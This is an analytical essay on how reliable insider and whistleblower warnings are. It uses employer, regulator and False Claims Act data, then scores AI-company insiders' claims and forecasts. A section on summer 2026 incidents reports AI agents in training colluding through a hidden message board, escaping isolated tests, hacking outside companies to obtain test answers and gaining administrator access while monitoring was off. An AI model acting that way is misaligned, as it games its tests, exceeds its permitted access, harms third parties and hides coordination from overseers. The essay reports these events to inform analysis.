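Employees make far more accusations to their employers and to regulators than to the press. The largest collection of figures is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems to employers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts safety concerns about American nuclear sites. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, publishes the outcomes of complaints from people who say their employer punished them for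 speaking up. Mayrell (2021), in *Digging Into FCA Stats*, used Justice Department records to follow lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person, often a former employee, sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money.

| Accusations | Share confirmed | What counts as confirmation | Who decides | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
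| Reports to employers, 2025 | 44% at the median organisation | Report is correct or partly correct | The employer | Reports with too little information to judge |
| Concerns about US reactors, 2020–2024 | 22% | Regulator substantiates the concern | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Most matters that plant managers raise officially |
| Concerns about other users of nuclear material, 2020–2024 | 47% | Regulator substantiates the concern | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Users whom state governments regulate |
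| US retaliation complaints, year to September 2023 | 0.6% upheld, 24% settled | Employer unlawfully punished the worker | OSHA, or the two sides if they settle | Whether the worker's original concern was right |
| False-claims suits that the government joined, 2009–2020 | 90% | Defendant pays something | The two sides or a court | Suits still secret or unfinished |
| False-claims suits that the government declined to join, 2009–2020 | 10% | Defendant pays something | The two sides or a court | Suits still secret or unfinished |

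These percentages range from under 1% to 90%, mostly because they measure different things, so averaging them would not show how often insiders are right in general.

An employer has a reason not to confirm a report against its own managers. Employers also differ widely in how they investigate or in what people report to them. Even excluding the top and bottom tenths of NAVEX's organisations, the share of reports confirmed ranges from 8% to 83%. The median organisation confirmed 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, but they are also harder to question, since at the median organisation only 31% of them returned to the system after making their report.

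The type of allegation matters even more. For each type, the table shows the share of reports that employers confirmed. It pools reports from all organisations, so those with many reports have more influence on the figures.

| Allegation | Confirmed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% |
| Breach of data privacy | 74% |
| Poor product quality or safety | 69% |
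| Danger to health and safety at work | 64% |
| Accounting or auditing misconduct | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Employers most often confirmed allegations that tend to leave records or physical traces, and least often those that require proof of motive. An accusation that an AI company skipped a safety test resembles the reports about product safety, while one that it dismissed someone for raising concerns resembles the reports about retaliation, which are hard to prove even when true. The exact percentages are unstable, though; the figure for accounting had been 61% a year earlier.

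Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million earlier reports from NAVEX's systems and found that employers confirmed second-hand reports about 48% more often than first-hand ones, even though an eyewitness should know more. This may be because people usually pass on only the stories they find convincing, while someone who feels mistreated may file a report even when the evidence is thin.

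The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no stake in protecting a plant's managers, but its figures include reports from plant operators as well as employees' accusations. In 2024, operators reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking. The commission separately counts allegations from workers at each site and looks more closely at any site with unusually many. The median reactor site had three in 2024, while Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11.

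At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department. They concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found that workers felt free to raise concerns. The jump in complaints was a good reason to investigate both sites, but nobody could have known from it alone which site had the problem.

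OSHA's figures look much worse for complainants. Of the 3,649 complaints it closed in the year to September 2023, it upheld 23 and dismissed 2,154. Another 868 were settled, 562 were withdrawn, and most of the few others went to court. An employer may settle because it was guilty or because it wanted to avoid the expense of contesting the complaint. Flawed investigations may also make the dismissals less reliable as evidence. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* describes an audit of investigations in a year ending in 2009, which found that about 80% had missed at least one essential step. OSHA may have improved since then. But even a perfect investigation would determine only whether the employer retaliated, so a worker could lose her case and still have been right about the danger she reported.

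False-claims suits begin in secret while the Justice Department investigates, typically for a little under two years. The department then declines to join about three-quarters of them. Whether it joins predicts the outcome well, partly because its lawyers have examined the evidence. But government lawyers and money also pressure a defendant to settle, and a whistleblower who has to continue alone may give up. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) found that the department's choices also depended on its resources and on how powerful the defendant was.

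The government's refusal to join a whistleblower's suit doesn't show that the accusation was false. Whistleblowers' suits brought in more than $5.3 billion in the year to September 2025 (Justice Department, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*). Of this, $2.3 billion came from suits that the government had declined to join (National Law Review, *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*, 2026). Some of the money may never be paid, because the year's totals include judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen (The Anti-Fraud Coalition, *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*).

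There is no meaningful figure for what share of tips prove correct at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives about 27,000 tips and 48 people who received awards, or one recipient for every 560 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure accuracy. About 12,000 of the tips came from two people, and most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, because cases take so long. The SEC also pays only for original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, so someone who correctly reports a smaller fraud, or one that investigators have already uncovered, gets nothing.

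These percentages describe accusations specific enough for an investigator to check, so warnings as vague as Mrinank Sharma's would hardly appear in them. NAVEX leaves out reports with insufficient information. At Quad Cities, an anonymous worker claimed that people were afraid to speak up, but the regulator found the claim too vague to evaluate.

### From a confirmation rate to a likelihood ratio

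A substantiation rate is the share of reports that turn out to be true. To calculate a report's likelihood ratio from it, we also need to know how common the misconduct is, including the cases that nobody reports.

The same substantiation rate can go with strong or weak evidence, depending on how common misconduct is. Suppose a company has 1,000 departments, employees accuse 100 of them of misconduct, and investigators correctly confirm 44 of the accusations and reject the other 56. The substantiation rate is 44%. If 100 departments have misconduct in all, employees accused 44% of the guilty departments and 56 of the 900 innocent ones, or about 6%, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 7. If 400 departments have misconduct, employees accused 11% of the guilty ones and about 9% of the innocent ones, and the ratio is only about 1.2.

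Someone judging whether a particular accusation is true doesn't always need the ratio. If 44% of past accusations of the same kind were true, 44% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this one is true. Raising that estimate because an insider made the accusation would count the accusation twice, since the 44% is already the rate for insiders' accusations.

Investigators also make mistakes. If they confirmed 70% of true reports and 10% of false ones, they would confirm 44% of all reports when about 57% were true. If they confirmed only 40% of true reports and no false ones, they could not reach 44% even if every report were true. A low confirmation rate can therefore result from poor investigations as well as from unfounded reports.

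Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) started instead with misconduct and asked who had exposed it. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers whistleblowers a reward, employees exposed 41%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties.

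"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?", a 2023 paper, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds ever come to light. If so, employees expose about 6% of all frauds. The absence of a whistleblower would then offer almost no reassurance, because its likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.94. To find the ratio for an accusation, we would also need to know how often employees publicly accuse honest companies, which research that starts with frauds can't show. If they accuse 1% of honest companies, the ratio is about 6, and if they accuse 3%, it is about 2.

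The number of internal reports at a company can also mislead, because a company with many may be healthier than one with none. Stubben and Welch found that a fairly large increase in internal reports went with about 7% fewer lawsuits later and 20% lower settlements. Managers at companies with more reports may have learned of problems in time to fix them, or employees may speak up more at companies that already treat complaints well.

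This is a reason not to rank AI companies by how many employees voice concern. But Stubben and Welch counted reports made within companies. The nuclear regulator worries when many workers bring concerns to it directly, because this may mean they no longer feel able to raise problems at the plant. A public resignation is more like a complaint to the regulator, unless the person simply wanted a larger audience.

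### Famous whistleblowers

People who defend a warning about AI often mention insiders who turned out to be right. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, wrote a memo warning that faulty seals could kill a crew. The following January, he and his colleagues argued against launching Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and seven people died. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman that the energy company could collapse in accounting scandals, and it went bankrupt that December.

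These cases prove that managers can ignore a correct warning from someone well placed to give it, but they don't show how often such warnings are correct, because the disasters made them famous. Suppose insiders give 1,000 serious warnings and 100 are right. If 30 of the correct warnings and 9 of the 900 false ones become famous, about 77% of famous warnings will be correct, compared with 10% of all warnings.

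A false accusation usually becomes famous only if someone acts on it. In January 2011 the carmaker Renault dismissed three executives after an anonymous letter led it to suspect them of selling secrets. Within about two months, the accusation had proved unfounded and the company had apologised. If Renault had thrown the letter away, nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

Lists of famous warnings can also leave out ones that were right. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier realised that the joints in the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper he had helped design, might fail in a strong wind. He told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night. The tower never fell, and the public did not learn of the danger until 1995. When a warning prevents a disaster, it also prevents the best evidence that it was correct, so it is easy to mistake for a false alarm. The usual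 list of famous whistleblowers is therefore biased in both directions, and nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

Boisjoly and Watkins also had the advantage of warning about specific seals and accounts, which other people could examine before the disaster, and some did.

### Choosing past cases to compare with

A base rate depends on which past cases we count. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked readers to imagine that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether that person should live there. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics.

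Suppose a former employee of an AI company reports, under her own name, that it skipped a required safety test. Figures for reports about product safety suggest a 69% chance that she is right, and those for reports from named employees suggest 50%. The figure for concerns about nuclear reactors, perhaps the closest match for a dangerous and highly technical industry, is 22%. There are no reliable statistics on AI companies, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't determine which figure to use. Somewhere between 20% and 70% seems a fair starting point for a specific report like hers, before considering her evidence or the company's reply. That range is wide, but it still rules out dismissing her report or treating the breach as proven.

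The same range doesn't apply to the claim that AI will escape human control. The people in these data were reporting things that had already happened or were happening, which an investigator could look into. Only Jacob Coxon's reports of events resemble theirs. His forecast that humans could lose control of AI by the end of 2027 is more like other insiders' predictions about their own technology, and there are few of those to count.

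One of the closest comparisons is with three nuclear engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, who resigned from General Electric in February 1976 and campaigned against nuclear power. Critics pointed out that they belonged to a spiritual movement that opposed it. Bridenbaugh was specifically concerned about the Mark I, a design for the containment structure meant to hold in radiation if a reactor fails. In 2011, after a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima in Japan, three reactors with Mark I containments melted down and released radiation. But the three men had also warned that nuclear technology endangered life on Earth, and nothing close to that has happened, so whether they were right depends on which of their claims we use.

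In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create new diseases. The work resumed under safety rules, and the feared outbreaks never came. James Watson, who had signed the appeal, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. But the rules may have prevented an accident, and the biologists had said only that the danger was possible.

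Even a careful list of insider warnings would be too short to give a useful rate. If someone found ten warnings and judged that three had come true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The warnings would also differ in how bad the predicted disaster was, and the person compiling the list would already know how each case had ended.

Counting past cases can't show how reliable warnings of human extinction are, even in principle, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Survivors would see only warnings that hadn't come true, whether such warnings are usually foolish or the danger has been real and people have been lucky. Counting is more useful for the smaller disasters that would probably come first, such as an AI system that causes serious damage after its developers' own staff had said in writing that it would.

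## How earlier warnings from AI company insiders turned out

Insiders have been warning the public about AI companies since at least 2022, and some of their claims are now old enough to check. The claims made between 2022 and 2025 are too few to give a reliable base rate, but they show which kinds of claims later evidence has supported.

### The scoring rule

Each claim gets one of four scores, based on the words its author used at the time:

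- Confirmed: documents, an admission by the company, or consistent accounts from several people with direct knowledge support it.
- Contradicted: evidence of the same quality goes against it.
- Still open: evidence could settle it, but nobody has published enough.
- Uncheckable: people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it.

A claim is specific if it names an event, a contract or a shortage that records could show, and general if it doesn't. Each claim gets its own score, even if one person made several. Forecasts are in a separate table because most of their dates have not arrived yet.

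### A claim of sentience

Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post in June 2022 that LaMDA, the Google chatbot system he had been testing, was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said. His evidence was a long conversation in which LaMDA produced descriptions of its own fears and feelings. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. When it dismissed him in July, it called his claims "wholly unfounded".

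Google had trained LaMDA on human dialogue, so it would have produced sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. Lemoine's conversation with it is therefore almost no evidence either way. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the features that leading theories associate with consciousness, and concluded that no current system was a strong candidate. Most researchers think Lemoine was wrong, but his claim can't be checked because there is no generally accepted test for sentience.

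### What the OpenAI board said about Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Altman returned five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. OpenAI then had the law firm WilmerHale review the affair. In March 2024 the company reported the firm's findings that trust had broken down for reasons other than concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

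Examples came out later. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. More followed in spring 2026, when several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Ilya Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

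Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*).

The Mendocino Voice lists four witnesses who, according to Musk's lawyer, had testified that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director. These sources are not independent, because Sutskever, Toner and McCauley made the original accusation and their testimony partly repeats it. Sutskever also said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati. Some witnesses have interests of their own. Murati runs a competing company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.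 But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board to justify removing him, so she is hard to dismiss as an enemy. Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return, but he said he did so to save the company, and he didn't withdraw what he had written.

Altman rejects the witnesses' description of him. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his removal, according to Daily Journal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on their merits, because he had sued too late. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against Altman's candour.

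The board's statement counts as confirmed under the scoring rule because several people with direct knowledge have described occasions that fit it. The statement said that Altman was not candid, which does not require that he intended to deceive anyone. This is the least secure of the confirmed scores, though. A reader who wants documents from the time, and gives little weight to witnesses with reasons to dislike Altman, could fairly call it open.

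### Computing power and "shiny products"

In a thread on 17 May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team, Superalignment, had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Goldman (2024) also quotes Leike's appeal to his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture: "I am counting on you."

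Evidence for the claim about computing power appeared four days later. OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" when it set the team up in July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Five of them supported Leike's account that the problem had worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that "we need to keep elevating our safety work".

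Leike's claim about the shortage is confirmed. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it would have meant 5% a year, and OpenAI could also have left most of it to the fourth year. So a first-year share far below 20% would not, by itself, have broken the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so the team could not receive the rest.

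Leike's claim about products is harder to judge. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to go through its new safety framework. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The evidence so far supports Leike, but one rushed launch doesn't establish what the whole company put first. Budgets, staffing records and minutes of launch decisions could do so, but OpenAI has not published them.

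### Secrecy and security

Daniel Kokotajlo and twelve co-signatories wrote in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 that AI companies have a lot of information about their systems' risks that the public can't see, and that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

The claim about agreements is confirmed, but readers learned little from it because Vox had published OpenAI's exit papers the month before. The claim about hidden information was more general, and its best confirmation came two years later, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen warning signs of a serious incident about eight weeks before the public heard of it.

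The most informative claim from that week appeared in The New York Times's report on the letter. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India containing an unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied this, but the company soon admitted that some of the tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them first.

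Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same episode at the 2026 trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that companies needed processes they followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. So Kokotajlo was right about the breach, even though he had heard of it second-hand. The breach did not show that anyone had been in danger.

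Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said on a podcast that June that the company's security had been "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He said he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had written about this, which he had shared with some of the board. A month later, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. The company had told its staff and board about the breach but not the public. Its spokeswoman said that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his dismissal and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

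The break-in was by one outsider, who OpenAI believed had no ties to a foreign government. Nobody has shown publicly that a foreign power stole OpenAI's models or would have succeeded if it had tried, so this claim is unresolved. The claim about the dismissal is also unresolved, because it depends on personnel records and the memories of people who disagree.

### Readiness and the race

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He had advised the company on how ready it was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere and was grateful for his work.

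Steven Adler announced his departure from OpenAI on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his post, in which he wrote, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and argued that it "pushes all to speed up", because even a responsible company has rivals who may cut corners. The article includes no reply to Adler from OpenAI. However, it quotes Altman welcoming competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the same day and saying that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, which came close to supporting Adler's point about speed.

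Adler's statement about alignment is also confirmed, although OpenAI had written much the same in July 2023, when it announced that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. Brundage's claim that the companies were not ready for AGI counts as confirmed too. As the next part of the record shows, OpenAI and Anthropic both failed in 2026 to contain models well short of AGI, and they could hardly have been readier for AGI two years earlier. His claim that the world was not ready is uncheckable, because nobody has said what a ready world would look like. Whether the race is too much of a gamble is also uncheckable, because it depends on the odds of disaster and on how much risk a person accepts.

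### The incidents of summer 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new models for internal use in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. This training runs many copies of a model at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked alone began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and how some reached the internet.

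In July, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI agents that were stuck on difficult problems looked for the answers outside the tests. They broke into systems at two other AI companies, Modal and Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

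OpenAI's staff failed to notice the agents' collusion for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). In OpenAI's slightly different later account, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. But the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

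The agents appear to have been trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack other companies. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents turned from their own problems to gathering passwords and access for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

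During these tests, the agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' models, and OpenAI had not turned on its system for monitoring their written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

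Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The word "escaped" in that title is a little misleading. Anthropic said a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out through unknown software flaws. Anthropic also said the models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring it adds before public release.

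By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). That number depends heavily on what investigators count as an incident, so it is a poor measure of how many models did anything dangerous.

The summer's events support several earlier warnings. Adler and Brundage had said that the companies could not yet align or safely handle advanced AI, and OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened. The Right to Warn signatories had complained that the public can't see what insiders see, and the signs noticed in May are a good example. The events also fit what Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in 2023, when he worried that models pick up unexpected behaviour and that companies would let them run code on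 their own.

The evidence supports Leike's and Aschenbrenner's warnings less clearly. OpenAI protected its products better than its internal experiments, which fits Leike's complaint, but this also makes sense because far more people use the products. The agents got worryingly far inside OpenAI's network, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner's warning, but they started from within it, unlike a foreign spy.

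OpenAI's response is mixed evidence on the race. The company paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and error, on hold. This is evidence against the view that it would never slow down for safety. But Nolan reports that two days after publishing its account of the incident, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. It could have done this while keeping the reinforcement learning run on hold if the new model was still at an earlier stage of training.

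The incidents are not evidence for or against Lemoine's claim about sentience or the board's claim about Altman. They are also weak evidence about extinction, because cheating on tests may be common among models even if AI never causes extinction. Even if break-ins like these were one and a half times as likely when AI was on course to escape human control permanently, they would raise a 10% prior probability of that outcome to only about 14%.

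### The scores

| Claim | Kind | Did the company or executive dispute it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, 2022: LaMDA is sentient | General | Yes | Uncheckable |
| OpenAI board, 2023: Altman was not consistently candid with it | General | Yes | Confirmed |
| Leike, 2024: his safety team struggled for computing power | Specific | No | Confirmed |
| Leike, 2024: safety took a back seat to products | General | Only in part | Still open, evidence favours it |
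| Right to Warn, 2024: confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking | Specific | No | Confirmed |
| Right to Warn, 2024: companies know of risks the public can't see | General | No | Confirmed |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Specific | Yes, then admitted it | Confirmed |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: OpenAI's security could not stop foreign theft | General | Yes | Still open |
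| Aschenbrenner, 2024: OpenAI dismissed him partly over his memo | Specific | Yes | Still open |
| Brundage, 2024: no leading company is ready for AGI | General | No | Confirmed |
| Brundage, 2024: the world is not ready for AGI | General | No | Uncheckable |
| Adler, 2025: no company has solved alignment | General | No | Confirmed |
| Adler, 2025: the race makes companies speed up | General | No | Confirmed |
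| Adler, 2025: the race is a very risky gamble | General | No | Uncheckable |

The specific claims did somewhat better. Later evidence confirmed three of the four, compared with five of the ten general ones. With so few claims, the difference could easily be chance. If the eight confirmations were assigned to the fourteen claims at random, at least three would go to specific claims about 41% of the time.

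The specific claims have a clearer advantage in how much readers could learn from them. Nobody seriously disputed four of the five confirmed general claims, and OpenAI had already published one of those four. A reader who knew the field would have accepted all four before any insider left. By contrast, Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's account of the tests in India, so the public learned something new about both Microsoft and Kokotajlo from the company's later admission. All three uncheckable claims were general, and releasing more documents won't make them checkable.

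No claim in the table is marked as contradicted, but this supports the insiders less than it seems to. A claim that gives no details is hard to contradict, and the companies hold most of the records that could refute the others. Someone who thinks Google's review was enough to refute Lemoine could reasonably mark his claim as contradicted.

### Forecasts and their record

Insiders have been more willing than most people to put dates on their forecasts, though few of the dates have arrived.

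| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI assistants come of age | August 2021 | 2026 | Came true |
| Hinton: AI becomes more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | May 2023 | 2028 to 2043 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner: models outpace many college graduates | June 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | Came true in mathematics and coding |
| Aschenbrenner: models can do an AI researcher's job | June 2024 | 2027 | Still open |
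| Aschenbrenner: the US government runs some kind of AGI project | June 2024 | 2027 or 2028 | Still open |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors: AI surpasses the best human programmers | April 2025 | March 2027 | Still open |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors: AI becomes superintelligent | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Still open |

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", is the best of these so far. He correctly expected chatbots to become popular and users to get better answers by having models work in steps. His estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations was close. He expected AI to match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened to nearly the extent he described.

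Outside forecasters at the time expected much slower progress. The month Kokotajlo's essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt published predictions about a test of competition mathematics, which he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI to score about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but it reached 50% in June 2022. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

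But Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, so its accuracy didn't come from anything he saw there. He had extended public trends in computing power and taken the results seriously, which an outsider could do too. The essay is a reason to respect his judgement about how fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence that employees know the future because of where they work.

Aschenbrenner published his forecasts in an essay called "Situational Awareness" after leaving OpenAI. His claim comparing models with college graduates was loose, since he did not say which tasks he meant. Still, according to Nolan, OpenAI presented a breakthrough by one of its models to the press in September 2026. Few mathematics graduates could match that breakthrough. Aschenbrenner also called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by then.

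Aschenbrenner's forecast was bold in 2024. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined estimate was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. That is a harder standard than doing one job, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The signatories of the July 2026 letter wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which roughly fits Aschenbrenner's timetable. Others, such as Andrew Ho, still see a gap.

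In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario they offered as one plausible path. Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI was already 2028, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. Early in 2026, his organisation graded its first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

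AI 2027 describes a company's safety team concluding, in January 2027, that its newest model could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it ever escaped. OpenAI's agents were breaking into servers six months before that date, but OpenAI describes them as looking for test answers, which is very different from trying to survive or spread.

Insiders have also expected too much too soon. In 2016 Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, and he has since said he spoke too broadly. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI was not writing that much of the code across the software industry by that September.

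Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner predicted how fast AI would improve more accurately than outside forecasters did, judging by the forecasts whose dates have passed. Neither has a comparable record of predicting harm. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and predicting the size of training runs gives little practice at estimating that risk.

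### Limits of the record

A handful of people made the fourteen scored claims, most of which concern one company. All were claims that journalists thought worth reporting and following up. An engineer who warned colleagues in 2023 about something that turned out to be harmless would not appear in the table.

Much of the evidence about these warnings comes from the same few people who gave them. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in its headline that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. The figure came from Kokotajlo, whose warning it seems to support, along with Leike's. In June 2025, two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) describes as drawing on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. The collection is useful, but readers who have already counted those insider accounts should not count them again.

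Anyone scoring old warnings also knows what happened next. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more foreseeable than the others did. Knowing about the July break-ins can similarly make a vague sentence from 2023 look like a prediction. Hinton's remark about models running their own code fits the incidents well, but he made many other remarks in the same months, and a scorer will naturally remember the one that fits.

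The results also depend on how a scorer divides the claims. Treating Adler's three statements as one would remove two confirmed general claims, and calling the board's statement open would remove another. If Adler's combined statement then counted as uncheckable, two of eight general claims would be confirmed, and the specific ones would look much better by comparison. It would be fairer to write down each claim on the day of the resignation, along with what would settle it, and later give the evidence to scorers who don't know who made the claim.

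Claims about extinction can't be scored, because nobody would be left to confirm one and a few years without extinction wouldn't refute one. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. If those odds are right, there is at least an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens and people remember Hinton as having been wrong.

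## How forecasters and analysts update on such warnings, with one case worked through

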